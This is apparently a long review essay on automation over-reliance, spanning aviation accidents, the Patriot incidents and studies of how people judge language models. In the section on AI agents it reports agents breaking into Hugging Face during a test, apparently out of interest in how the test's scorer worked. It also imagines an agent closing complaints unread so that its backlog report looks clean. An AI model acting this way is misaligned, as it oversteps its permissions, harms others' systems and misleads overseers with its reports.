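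The same data cast some doubt on the effort explanation. Participants with the aid found the experiment just as difficult as those without it, reported trying just as hard and tracked the target no better. If they saved effort by not checking the gauges, they didn't notice the saving or use it to improve their tracking. In a second experiment, with 144 students, two-person crews made about as many errors as people working alone.

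A person can make a commission error by not looking at the gauges, by looking without taking in what they show, or by taking it in and deciding that the aid must be right. Sheridan's third step, in which operators attribute a surprise to the machine's superior wisdom, can occur only in the last case. Counting how many wrong instructions people follow doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Trials with pilots suggest that people may over-rely on automation even when their beliefs about it are correct. Aviation Today describes simulated flights, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, in which an alerting system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that there were five other indicators of a fire, but virtually all the pilots shut down an engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough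 to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

These pilots already had the right belief but did not act on it, which is not what one would expect from Sheridan's argument. However, a questionnaire completed in calm conditions may measure what pilots know to be the right answer, which may differ from what they thought when the message appeared.

### Confusion about the mode

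A pilot may know exactly what every autopilot mode does and still be wrong about which one is active. Sheridan and Nadler describe an Airbus A300 that was descending off the coast of Florida with its autothrottles holding the speed. The autothrottles were no longer holding it when the aircraft levelled off, and the aircraft slowed to almost 40 knots below the speed the pilots had set and stalled. The crew apparently believed that the automation was still controlling the speed.

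A single button press could disengage the system. The only signs were an indicator changing from green to amber and a light on another button going out. The NTSB noted that other aircraft had warnings that continued until the crew silenced them.

Something similar happened before an A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore. One pilot switched off his flight director, the system that shows pilots how to steer, and assumed that his colleague would do the same. With both off, the autothrottle would have controlled the speed, as the recommended procedure required. The colleague left his on, so when they selected a lower altitude, the automation entered a descent mode in which the autothrottle didn't control the speed.

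These pilots could have made the same mistake with an accurate idea of the automation's abilities, even though thinking it was responding to something when it wasn't fits a broad definition of misattributed intelligence. An autothrottle can control speed, and the one on the A300 had been doing so shortly before. This suggests a test for any accident. If the crew would have made the error even with a correct understanding of what the machine could and couldn't do, the error probably didn't come from an exaggerated view of its intelligence.

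*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* raises the possibility that such events are breakdowns in coordination between crews and automation, rather than the fault of the pilots or the amount of automation. On that view, a crew needs to know what the automation is doing now, much as pilots need to know what their colleagues are doing.

Pilots can also have a false idea of how automation works and still resist what it does. In 1994, for example, the pilots of an A300 approaching Nagoya accidentally engaged a mode for abandoning a landing, and the nose rose unexpectedly. The pilot tried to correct this from the start by pushing the control column forward, which would have disconnected the autopilot in most circumstances but did not in this mode. The autopilot kept trimming the nose up while he pushed it down, until the aircraft became uncontrollable.

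### What the crews believed in three accidents

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground off Nantucket in 1995 without injuring anyone. Repairs cost $2 million, and the owners lost another $5 million in revenue. The ship's autopilot used satellite (GPS) signals to stay on course, and a radar display used the same signals to show the ship's position. The cable from the GPS antenna frayed in a place where sailors often walked. When the system lost the signal, it switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its heading and speed. It stopped correcting for wind and tide, which carried the ship towards the shore.

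The system displayed its mode in text, but this didn't attract the officers' attention. The NTSB attributed the accident to over-reliance on the automated display and to poor training by the management. In a passage that Sheridan and Nadler quote, the investigators said the officers were in effect "sailing the map display" when they should have been using navigation aids and information from lookouts.

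The officers evidently believed that the display showed the ship's true position. It had done so until the cable failed, so a navigator who understood GPS could have made the same mistake. The accident therefore meets the test for mode confusion. It also involved complacency, because the officers had other ways of finding their position and did not use them properly. Moray and Inagaki's argument is a weak defence here, because an unnoticed position error is far more dangerous near shoals than in the open sea, and the officers should have checked more often as they approached land.

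One episode comes closer to Sheridan's third step. According to the NTSB, the second officer never saw a buoy he expected to pass, but he told the master that the ship had passed it. The display showed the ship on its track, and he thought the radar might have failed to pick up the buoy. He had noticed a discrepancy and explained it in the machine's favour, but he could do this by trusting the position, as people do with a paper chart, without thinking that the machine was wise.

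The crew of Asiana flight 214, which struck a seawall at San Francisco in 2013, did not notice that the autothrottle had stopped controlling their airspeed. According to Sheridan, the accident report blamed "expectancy, workload, fatigue and automation reliance". Workload and fatigue support the attention account. Expectancy, the tendency to see what one expects, helps explain how three pilots could miss both the change of mode and the falling speed.

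The NTSB also found that the pilot flying misunderstood how the autopilot and autothrottle worked together. He told investigators he had expected the autothrottle to add power if the speed fell too low. It does so in most modes, but not in the one his actions had triggered.

This belief comes closer to Sheridan's second step than anything in the Royal Majesty case, and the result of the test is different. A pilot who fully understood the autothrottle would have known that nothing was guarding the speed once it entered that mode, though he might still have missed the mode change. The actual pilot's belief was a reasonable generalisation from the other modes, and nothing suggests that he was in awe of the system.

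**The Patriot incidents.** During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, attributes the system's attacks on friendly aircraft to errors in classifying what the radar was tracking. It also reports that Patriot successfully engaged ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode while operators monitored it. Operators therefore had good reasons to rely on it against ballistic missiles, the task that had shaped its reputation.

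The classification errors were failures of the machine's model of the world, like those of MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX. The crews' part in them is harder to assess. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, and that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Soldiers expecting missiles would not have found such a warning odd, so they had no need to explain it by crediting the machine with superior wisdom. They also had little time or independent information with which to question the classification.

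Training may also have discouraged operators from questioning the system. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the system was largely automatic and that operators had been trained to trust its software. If an army teaches its soldiers to rely on a machine, their reliance is evidence of the army's opinion of it, and they may have no strong opinion themselves.

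Hawley and colleagues also think that moving operators from direct control to supervision can erode their skills and their situational awareness, meaning their grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. An operator who has lost both may be right to doubt her own judgement, and may defer to a machine she thinks quite poorly of. The official findings support classification errors, shortage of time and training as explanations for the Patriot incidents. They include too little about what the crews thought the system knew for anyone to confirm or rule out misattributed intelligence as a cause.

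### The table of 38 failures

None of the 38 labels in the table of failures in Sheridan and Nadler's 2006 report mentions mystification, which seems to count against Sheridan's mechanism. (The report's abstract gives 37 events.) Two labels mention over-reliance, those for the China Airlines dive of 1985 and the Royal Majesty grounding.

However, the table can't show how common the mechanism is, because the events were chosen to teach lessons about design, not sampled at random. Some have little or nothing to do with automation, so no operator could have overrated a machine's intelligence in them. These include a confusing ballot paper in Florida, a contaminated batch of polio vaccine and a steel oxygen bottle that a magnet pulled into a hospital scanner.

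Even a perfect random sample of 38 would leave a lot of uncertainty. If mystification caused 7% of all failures, about 6% of such samples would contain no examples of it. The table is therefore compatible with a true rate of a few per cent, and a few per cent of serious accidents would be worth preventing.

The labels are also too brief to record what operators thought. Each event has one short description and marks in up to four columns, for design, procedure, management and training, which according to the report reflect the author's judgement. There is no column for operators' beliefs, so if someone had been in awe of a computer, the table would probably have recorded it as a training problem.

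The number of events that count as over-reliance depends partly on how Sheridan and Nadler label a 1997 light aircraft crash. The pilot, who was not qualified to fly on instruments, took off in weather that required them and hit trees on a ridge about two hours later. In the text, they call this over-reliance on automation, because he seems to have depended on GPS to make up for his lack of training. In the table, they attribute it to impatience and a lack of training or judgement. If they had labelled it over-reliance there too, the total would be three.

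This case is unusual because someone spoke to the pilot before he took off. The pilot said his GPS was working and he would be all right as long as he kept the attitude indicator steady. The remark suggests that he overestimated what he could do with the instruments, but he doesn't seem to have thought they would keep him safe.

The table shows only that two researchers, one of whom had been warning about mystification for decades, reviewed a varied collection of failures and described none of them as mystification. Either mystification is uncommon in serious failures or accident investigations rarely record the evidence that would reveal it.

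Better evidence would have to capture what operators look at and believe at the moment of the error, since the explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | What the operator does | What should reduce the error |
|---|---|---|
| Misattributed intelligence | Notices something odd and assumes that the machine has a good reason | Learning what the machine can't sense or take into account |
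| Attention | Doesn't look at the evidence because other tasks compete for attention | Having fewer other tasks |
| Reasonable rare checking | Checks as often as the known risks justify | More frequent checks, but at a higher total cost |
| Saving effort | Has time to check but doesn't bother | Making the check easier |
| Mode confusion | Thinks that a different mode is active | A signal of the current mode that is hard to miss |

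Researchers could stop a flight simulation just after the automation does something unexpected and ask pilots what it is doing, why, and what information it has. Eye-tracking would show whether they had looked at the contrary evidence. A pilot who had looked at it and answered that the autopilot must have detected something would be a clear example of Sheridan's third step. Cockpit voice recordings from real accidents sometimes contain such remarks, and investigators could search the recordings for them systematically.

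Researchers could also adapt the air traffic experiment to test the role of beliefs directly. They would give two groups of controllers the same aid and workload and tell both how often the aid missed conflicts, but tell only one group that it had no information about pilots' intentions. If that group looked at the radar more and caught more of the conflicts caused by a change of course, the other group probably relied on the aid too much at least partly because they overestimated the information it had. If both groups looked at the radar equally rarely, attention or effort would be the more likely cause.

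## Whether the claim holds for language models and AI agents

Sheridan was describing autopilots and process controllers when he argued that automation does what people set it to do without understanding. Language models, by contrast, learn from huge amounts of text to continue a passage, and their makers then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it search the web, run programs or send messages, often for many steps without anyone checking. If such systems understand a good deal, operators who credit them with understanding may be right, and Sheridan's argument would fail at its second step.

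### Ability and aims

"Unintelligent" is out of date as a general description of automation. Epoch AI, a research organisation, maintains a set of very hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath Tier 4. When it launched the set in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of them. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version, according to QbitAI's report *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Expecting the system to fail at these problems because it is a machine would have been wrong in nearly every case, though people can still dispute whether it understands mathematics as a mathematician does.

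More ability doesn't remove single-mindedness, which is a separate property. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that the agents seemed to be driven mainly by an interest in how the test's scorer worked.

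The distinction matters more as machines improve, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent has the skill to complete a job 70% of the time, and that in 5% of jobs, whatever its skill, it pursues something its operator would not accept. If the two faults are independent, 33.5% of jobs go wrong, and about 15% of those involve a wrong aim. If the agent's skill rises to 99%, only about 6% of jobs go wrong, but 84% of those involve a wrong aim. The operator is far better off, because failures have fallen by more than four fifths. However, in most of the remaining failures the agent works competently towards the wrong end, and the operator cannot predict these failures from its skill.

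An operator can be right that an agent is highly intelligent but wrong to conclude that it will account for things she never mentioned. This helps make sense of Sheridan's later suggestion that people should judge intelligent automation by attributes such as loyalty, which concern a machine's aims more than its skill.

### The claim restated

Sheridan's argument can survive if its first two steps refer to a particular task instead of to intelligence in general:

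1. The machine lacks some ability, information or concern that the task at hand requires.
2. The operator believes that it has what it lacks.
3. She therefore puts an unexpected action down to something the machine knows and she doesn't.
4. She accepts the action without checking it.

An operator over-credits a machine on a task if she overestimates the probability that it will do the task acceptably, and under-credits it if she underestimates that probability. The same person can over-credit a model's arithmetic and under-credit its knowledge of law. A better model is more likely to succeed on most tasks, but whether the operator's error shrinks also depends on how her estimate changes. Her estimate may rise faster than the model improves if she keeps hearing about impressive results on other tasks.

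Asking which sensor or instruction could have supplied a piece of information is a good way to find out whether an autopilot has it. This works less well for a language model, because its training text contains a great deal that its user has never read, and it may well produce a correct fact that nobody gave it. The question is still useful for facts about the particular situation. Even a model that can solve research problems in mathematics has no information about a customer's call this morning to cancel an order, unless someone has entered it or connected the model to a system that records the call.

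Higher ability also changes the third step. As a machine becomes right more often, assuming that it has noticed something the operator missed becomes a better rule of thumb. The restated argument therefore applies to fewer surprises than Sheridan's original did, but an operator who has benefited from deferring to the machine may be less ready for the exceptions.

### What people infer from one answer

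People credit language models with considerable ability to think. In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Stone (2025) surveyed 529 people, who rated ChatGPT higher on thinking than infants, animals and robots, but not higher than adults. They rated its capacity for experience lower than that of everything else on the list except robots. News stories that described language models in human terms produced the same ratings as stories that described them in computational terms. Stronger messages may have more effect. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that describing the systems as companions changes which capacities people think they have.

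Nobody can mark such ratings right or wrong, because there is no agreed answer to how much a chatbot thinks compared with an infant. Testing the restated claim requires predictions about particular tasks. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such predictions. Participants saw a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers did not name the model. The questions came from 79 standard test tasks, on subjects including law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

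For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one did not change what people expected on the other. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's expectations, and used mostly those. Given one pair that had changed people's expectations and one that had not, BERT ranked the first higher 81% of the time.

BERT predicted that people would give a model little credit on a hard chemistry question for getting an easy colour question right, but would expect less of it if it got the easy one wrong. On average, it put the chance that people would change their minds at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. These results don't suggest that people are simply gullible. Giving more weight to failures on easy questions would be a good way to judge a person, since someone who can't do easy sums can rarely do hard ones.

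The tasks that are difficult for language models aren't always the ones that are difficult for people. Llama-2 70B, one of the models in the study, worked out an economic quantity correctly but then failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of which player was in which position in one football puzzle but failed at another with nearly the same wording. In both cases, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the second question right. They were inferring competence from performance, as Brooks described.

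Vafa and colleagues then asked whether better models lead people to form better expectations. They used BERT, rather than a survey about each model, to estimate what people would believe after seeing one answer. If b is the estimated belief that the model will get the next question right, the estimate scored b when the model was right and α(1 − b) when it was wrong. They rescaled the totals to between 0 and 1. Setting α to 1 counts undue confidence and undue doubt equally. Setting it to 99 corresponds to a user who would rely on the model only if at least 99% sure it was right.

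| Model | Score with α = 1 | Score with α = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models tested, GPT-4 ranked first when α was 1 and last when it was 99. The paper concludes that larger models can induce false confidence when mistakes do more harm. The ranking supports this only weakly, because the scores at α = 99 are so close together. At that setting, a model's score depends almost entirely on the questions it got wrong, and roughly equals the simulated users' average doubt that it would answer them correctly. The scores therefore imply that users gave each model a little over a 60% chance of answering correctly on questions it went on to fail, with hardly any difference between the weakest model and the strongest. A user who insisted on being 99% sure might seldom act on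 a belief that weak.

The models are also old, and participants had only one answer to judge by. Someone who has used a system for months has seen many of its mistakes, although its makers may replace it with a version that makes different ones.

### From belief to reliance

A belief about a machine matters to Sheridan's argument only if it changes what people do. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, studied this with 410 American adults in the summer of 2024. Participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. They also rated how conscious ChatGPT was and how capable it was of 20 mental states, half related to intelligence, such as planning and reasoning, and half to experience, such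 as fear and hope.

People who thought ChatGPT more intelligent took its advice more often. Among those who credited it with little or no feeling, an intelligence rating 10 points higher on the 100-point scale went with taking about 3 percentage points more advice. People who credited it with more feeling took slightly less advice. Those who thought it more conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but there was strong evidence that they did not follow its advice more.

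The study by Colombatto and colleagues is closer to Sheridan's second step than the experiments on names, voices and politeness, because it connects people's beliefs about what a machine can do with what they did next. The connection is still a correlation, because the researchers did not vary how intelligent ChatGPT seemed. People who like the product may both rate it highly and follow its advice.

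This reliance made little difference to participants' accuracy. The researchers had taken the advice from earlier participants, not ChatGPT, and it was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for participants' own first answers. When the two disagreed, people switched 58% of the time, and their final accuracy was 63.1%. With two possible answers and two almost equally accurate sources, each source is right in about half of their disagreements, so switching could hardly help or hurt. Participants over-credited this adviser only because the researchers had labelled it ChatGPT. The real ChatGPT would probably have been much better than participants at comparing populations, and then the people who rated it most intelligent and followed it most would have done best.

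A study of machine translation found a similar association with trust. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 306 people passages that a program called TransLingo had supposedly translated from English into Chinese and back. People who rated the translation more highly also thought the program more intelligent (a standardised coefficient of 0.77). Those who thought it more intelligent trusted it more, partly because they also rated it higher on understanding, anticipating and planning.

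The researchers had prepared all the passages in advance, so participants were crediting TransLingo with understanding texts it had not translated. Participants had no way to know this, and it is reasonable to infer skill from good work. The results are also correlational, and nobody had to rely on a translation. Participants gave all their ratings in a single questionnaire, where people who are generous on one question tend to be generous on the next. Some of the scales also measured nearly the same thing, since one of the "anthropomorphism" questions asked how smart the program seemed.

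### Trusting the answer or trusting the machine

Unlike an autopilot, a language model can give a fluent explanation for almost any answer, right or wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people could judge answers from such explanations. Each of the 301 participants read answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities that the models assigned to their answers, which users don't normally see.

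Models assigned a higher probability to a right answer than to a wrong one between 75% and 78% of the time. Participants' estimates were higher for the right answer only about 59% or 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

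The size of the overestimate depends on how Steyvers and colleagues chose the questions. To cover the full range of model confidence, they included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. The same estimates would probably have been closer to the models' actual accuracy on an ordinary selection of questions. The choice of questions does less to explain why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

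Participants may have thought the model knew the subject, which would be misattributed intelligence, or they may just have found its explanation convincing, as they might a textbook page by an unknown author. Experiments on medical advice show that a convincing explanation is enough to cause over-trust. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions that people had asked doctors on a health website and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated the accuracy of the AI answers as high in 56% of cases and low in 44%.

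In one experiment, participants could not tell which answers a doctor had written, guessing correctly 50% to 53% of the time. In another, 96 people rated answers without knowing where they came from:

| Average rating | Doctors | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Likelihood of following the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

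Participants rated the less accurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers, and said they were about as likely to follow them. But they did not know that a machine had written any of the answers, so they can't have credited it with too much intelligence. They trusted the text itself, although to an observer this would look like over-trust in a machine. Telling such readers that language models have no medical understanding would help them only if they also knew that a language model had written the answer.

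In a third experiment, the researchers added labels saying who had written the answers, and these were not always true. Participants trusted the accurate AI answers more when they were labeled as a doctor's than when they were labeled as AI's. The labels made little difference to most of the other ratings. If people were generally in awe of AI's medical knowledge, the label "AI" should have raised their trust.

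The label "low accuracy" also covers some answers that may not have been bad, such as those whose accuracy three physicians judged "maybe" and the fourth judged "yes". The physicians also knew that AI had written the answers, which may have affected their verdicts.

### Crediting a machine with too little

Shekar and colleagues tested the physicians for such a bias. Three of the four also rated the doctors' answers, and they rated the AI answers as significantly less accurate, weaker and less complete. Six other physicians rated both kinds of answer without knowing the source and found no significant difference. The contrast is only suggestive, because there were few physicians and the two groups were different people. If it is right, the experts gave the AI answers too little credit because they knew a machine had written them.

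Correcting a machine can also make people think less of it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, used a simulated system that drew boxes around objects in pictures. Participants who corrected the boxes rated the system as less accurate, and trusted it less, than those who only marked its answers right or wrong. All the participants thought it got worse over time, although its accuracy never changed. Correcting the system had no such effect in a text-sorting task, where people adjusted the list of words that best showed a passage's topic. Participants in that task thought the system improved over time, though it had not. The researchers suggest that the results differed because the choice of words is partly a matter of opinion, whereas whether an object is in a box is not.

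These systems were not chatbots, but chatbot users also spend a lot of time correcting objective mistakes. The result seems to conflict with Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust it. Both could be true, because people may prefer a machine they can correct but form a low opinion of it from having to correct it so often.

The inference that Vafa and colleagues studied can also lead people to underestimate a model. If one wrong answer to an easy question lowers people's expectations on harder ones, a user who sees a model make a silly mistake may stop using it for work it does well.

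Under-crediting machines does more harm as they improve. Suppose a user is right 60% of the time on some type of question and a model is right 95% of the time. She will be wrong 40% of the time if she always keeps her own answer, but only 5% of the time if she always accepts the model's. Taken as general advice to distrust machines, Sheridan's warning would do her more harm than good unless the model's errors are at least eight times as harmful as her own. That can happen, since a model's rare mistakes may be ones that no person would make and nobody is looking for.

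### Whether a less able operator can recognise mistakes

The user in this example gains most from the model on questions she knows least about, where she is also least able to see when it is wrong. The multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues give some evidence of how people do in this position. Participants, few of whom had any expertise in the subjects, read the model's answer to each question before giving their own. They gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they did slightly worse than the model, getting 33% right compared with its 39%.

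But the models were right on about half of all the questions, so the 39% means that participants tended to overrule them on questions where the models were less accurate than usual. Participants could sometimes sense that an answer was wrong without knowing the right one. In 28% of the cases where they overruled a model, neither answer was right. A participant who could have looked up the answer would have done better to check when she had doubts than to rely on her own guess.

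Showing people the evidence doesn't always prevent over-trust. In Mao and colleagues' study, participants read either simple stories or passages from a nineteenth-century translation of Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*. Some saw a smooth version that ChatGPT had written, while others saw a fuller version in which a researcher had restored lost content. The original text was on the screen in every case. Readers of the stories rated the fuller version higher for quality (5.85 out of 7, compared with 5.27). Readers of the philosophy rated the two versions almost equally (5.23 and 5.21), although the smooth version had lost far more. Its vocabulary overlap with the original was 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.45 for the fuller version.

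Difficulty is one possible reason, but the stories and the philosophy also differed in length, period and subject. The two versions were shown at different times between 2023 and 2025, when people's familiarity with AI was changing. Readers of the philosophy may have noticed the losses and thought the easier prose made up for them.

Knowledge of the subject may affect how people respond to an adviser, as well as how well they can check its advice. In the investment experiment by Reani and colleagues, people with little financial knowledge who found the AI adviser more human saw less risk in following it, apparently because they thought it more competent. Among people who knew more about finance, those who found it more human saw more risk. This too is a correlation, and people who see more risk don't necessarily spot bad recommendations.

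Less able operators can still catch some errors, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Someone who can't solve an equation can substitute the proposed solution and see whether the two sides match, and someone who can't write a program can run it on cases where she already knows the result. The China Airlines captain had a similarly simple check once he could see the horizon. Medical advice and translations of difficult prose have no such simple test, so the operator has to rely on her own knowledge, another expert or the model's own indications of its reliability.

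A model's stated confidence is least reliable on hard tasks, where users need it most. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), current models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. A user who takes their confidence at face value will therefore tend to check easy answers too much and hard ones too little. Choosing a more accurate model doesn't reliably solve this. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared the confidence that 15 models stated on 200 questions with how often they were right, and the most accurate model's confidence was not the most reliable. Two models did better than the human tester on this measure, but several with reasonable accuracy did worse than a simple baseline.

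Operators are better placed to spot a fault in a machine's aims than one in its technical work. Someone who asks an agent to reduce a backlog of complaints can object if it closes them all unread, even if she can't program as well as it does. But she needs to see how it reduced the backlog, because a report of no outstanding complaints would look the same whether the agent had resolved them or only closed them.

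## What makes operators judge a machine's abilities more accurately

Operators who credit a machine with too much intelligence need an accurate idea of what it can do, not just a lower opinion of it. Lee and See use three measures of how well trust fits a machine. Calibration is how closely the level of trust matches the machine's ability. Resolution is how much trust changes when ability changes. Specificity is how narrowly trust applies. An operator whose trust has high functional specificity trusts each function or mode according to its own ability, and one whose trust has high temporal specificity adjusts it from moment to moment.

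An invented example shows how these measures differ. A machine is right 99% of the time in ordinary conditions and 70% of the time in abnormal ones, which make up 5% of situations. For simplicity, trust here means the share of the machine's answers that an operator expects to be right.

| | Ordinary | Off-nominal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine's accuracy | 99% | 70% | 97.6% |
| What Anna expects | 99% | 99% | 99% |
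| What Ben expects | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| What Clara expects | 80% | 51% | 78.6% |

Anna's trust matches the machine's accuracy in ordinary conditions but is 29 points too high in off-nominal ones, because the accuracy drops by 29 points and her trust stays the same. This is a failure of resolution, and her trust also lacks temporal specificity. Ben's trust doesn't change either, but anyone who compared it with the machine's overall record would call him well calibrated. Clara trusts the machine too little in all conditions, but her trust falls by the right amount when conditions change.

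Resolution matters because the machine's errors are concentrated in off-nominal conditions. In every 100 situations, it makes an average of 0.95 errors in ordinary conditions and 1.5 in off-nominal ones, so 61% of its errors come from 5% of the situations. If a check always reveals an error, an operator who recognised off-nominal situations and checked only those would catch 61% of the errors with a twentieth of the checks needed to cover every situation. Anna and Ben have no reason to check one situation more than another. A general warning that the machine makes mistakes might lead Anna to expect it to be right 90% of the time in both conditions. That would improve her estimate for off-nominal conditions but worsen it for ordinary ones, and she still wouldn't know when to check.

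Making operators suspicious is therefore a poor goal for training. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency caught 53.4% of the failures of automation whose reliability stayed constant, while the others caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, though they say this needs more research.

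They also distinguish three kinds of information that trust can rest on: what a machine does (performance), how it does it (process) and why its designers built it (purpose). People infer one from another. In Sheridan's second step, operators credit automation with more understanding than it has, which is a bad inference from performance to process. Explaining how the machine works can correct that inference. Getting operators to check the machine more often can catch errors whatever they believe. Since both can reduce over-reliance, a fall in errors doesn't show that anyone's beliefs have changed.

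### Teaching how the machine works

Sheridan ended his 2014 article by advising pilots and air traffic controllers to try to understand the automation's activation logic, the rules for when each function switches on or off, and to complain if the training or documentation doesn't make it clear. He also advised them to know the automation's limits, remember which mode they have set, and know how to take back manual control and how long that takes.

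Teaching operators how a machine works addresses their mistaken beliefs about it directly. Learning one fact about the autothrottle's activation logic would have corrected the Asiana pilot's belief that it would add power if the speed fell too low.

Sheridan cites no trial of his advice. In their 2006 report, Sheridan and Nadler rank training second to better design among remedies for human error. They say training should ensure that operators' mental models are correct, because people tend to catch their errors of action but not of thought. A pilot who presses the wrong button usually sees something happen, but a false belief about the autopilot may have no visible effect for years.

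The pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire message showed that correct knowledge doesn't always change what people do. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude in their review that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This doesn't rule out training that reduces the bias, and it is consistent with the view that false beliefs cause only some of the errors.

Teaching operators a system's logic gets harder as the system grows, and a language model has no list of modes to learn. But its users can still learn what information it has. For example, they can learn in one sentence that an assistant can't see changes made to an order since midnight, so they know when to check for themselves.

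### Letting trainees see the machine fail

Telling people that a machine can fail is easier than letting them experience a failure. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared the two in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. Their 23 participants, all engineering students, supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check the aid's output by clicking to reveal tank levels, flow rates and graphs for 10 seconds each.

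The experimenters warned everyone that the aid might fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the participants, it worked perfectly in training. For the others, it failed to announce two of ten faults, and the experimenters told them afterwards how well they had detected faults. Everyone then worked through a 100-minute session with 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

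| | Warned only | Warned and shown missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks for information per minute, with no alarm showing | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Missed the first unannounced fault | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second unannounced fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Seeing the aid miss alarms in training made a large difference the first time it missed one in the test. By the second miss, the group that had only been warned had almost caught up, presumably because most of them had just been fooled by the first. The benefit of this kind of training is that people first experience the aid's failure where it does no harm.

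Missed alarms in training did not protect people against the wrong diagnosis. Conversely, in an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, trainees who had met wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly but didn't monitor the system more closely when no alarm was showing. Bahner and colleagues take this as a sign of high functional specificity, which they consider desirable. It is desirable when one function really is more reliable than the other, but here the aid could fail in both ways, and participants guarded only against the failure they had already met. They recommend that training include failures of every function.

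Letting trainees see an alarm fail to sound mainly increases checking. They learn that the alarm can fail, but not necessarily what information it lacked. The experimenters counted participants' clicks and did not ask what information they thought the aid had.

More checking wouldn't have prevented every error, either. About 80% of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had skipped some of the readings that would have exposed it, but the other 20%, three or four people, had looked at all of them. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used later experiments to distinguish people who discount information that contradicts the aid from people who look at it without taking it in. Showing more readings to people who discount them wouldn't help, because they would discount those too.

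The experiment did not measure whether exposure to failure makes trainees underrate a reliable system. The aid missed a fifth of the faults in training, so trainees might rate a real system far too low if it missed only one in a thousand. Dietvorst and colleagues showed that people readily abandon a good forecaster after seeing its mistakes, and Manzey and colleagues found that an aid's failures affect people more strongly than its successes do. Instructors could tell trainees the true failure rate, but it is unclear whether this would outweigh the experience of seeing the aid fail. It is also unclear how long the benefit of the training lasts, because Bahner and colleagues held the training and the test in the same four-hour session.

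### Showing what the machine is doing

Sheridan and Nadler put design first among their remedies, including immediate feedback and displays that show the state of each part of the system. Several of the accidents they describe show why. In 1994 an ATR-72 airliner met icing near Chicago. The crew could see the ice on the wings, but they didn't know that the autopilot was countering a turn to the right. When the autopilot reached its limit, it disconnected, as its designers intended, and the aircraft rolled so suddenly that the crew could not recover. A display of how much the autopilot was correcting could have warned them, and could have warned the China Airlines crew nine years earlier.

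Designers tend to fix the warning that failed in the last accident. In 1972 the crew of a Lockheed L-1011 were all busy with a faulty indicator light when someone accidentally switched off the autopilot's altitude hold, and the aircraft descended slowly into the Florida Everglades. Most autopilots now give an obvious alert when they disconnect, but an A300 that stalled off Florida two decades later had no comparable alert for its autothrottle.

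Such displays help operators adjust their trust as conditions change. They correct false beliefs about what a machine is doing now. To correct the belief that it understands more than it does, a display would also have to show what the machine has no data on. In the air traffic experiment, a note reading "assumes no turn" beside each predicted path would have shown controllers which conflicts they still had to find for themselves.

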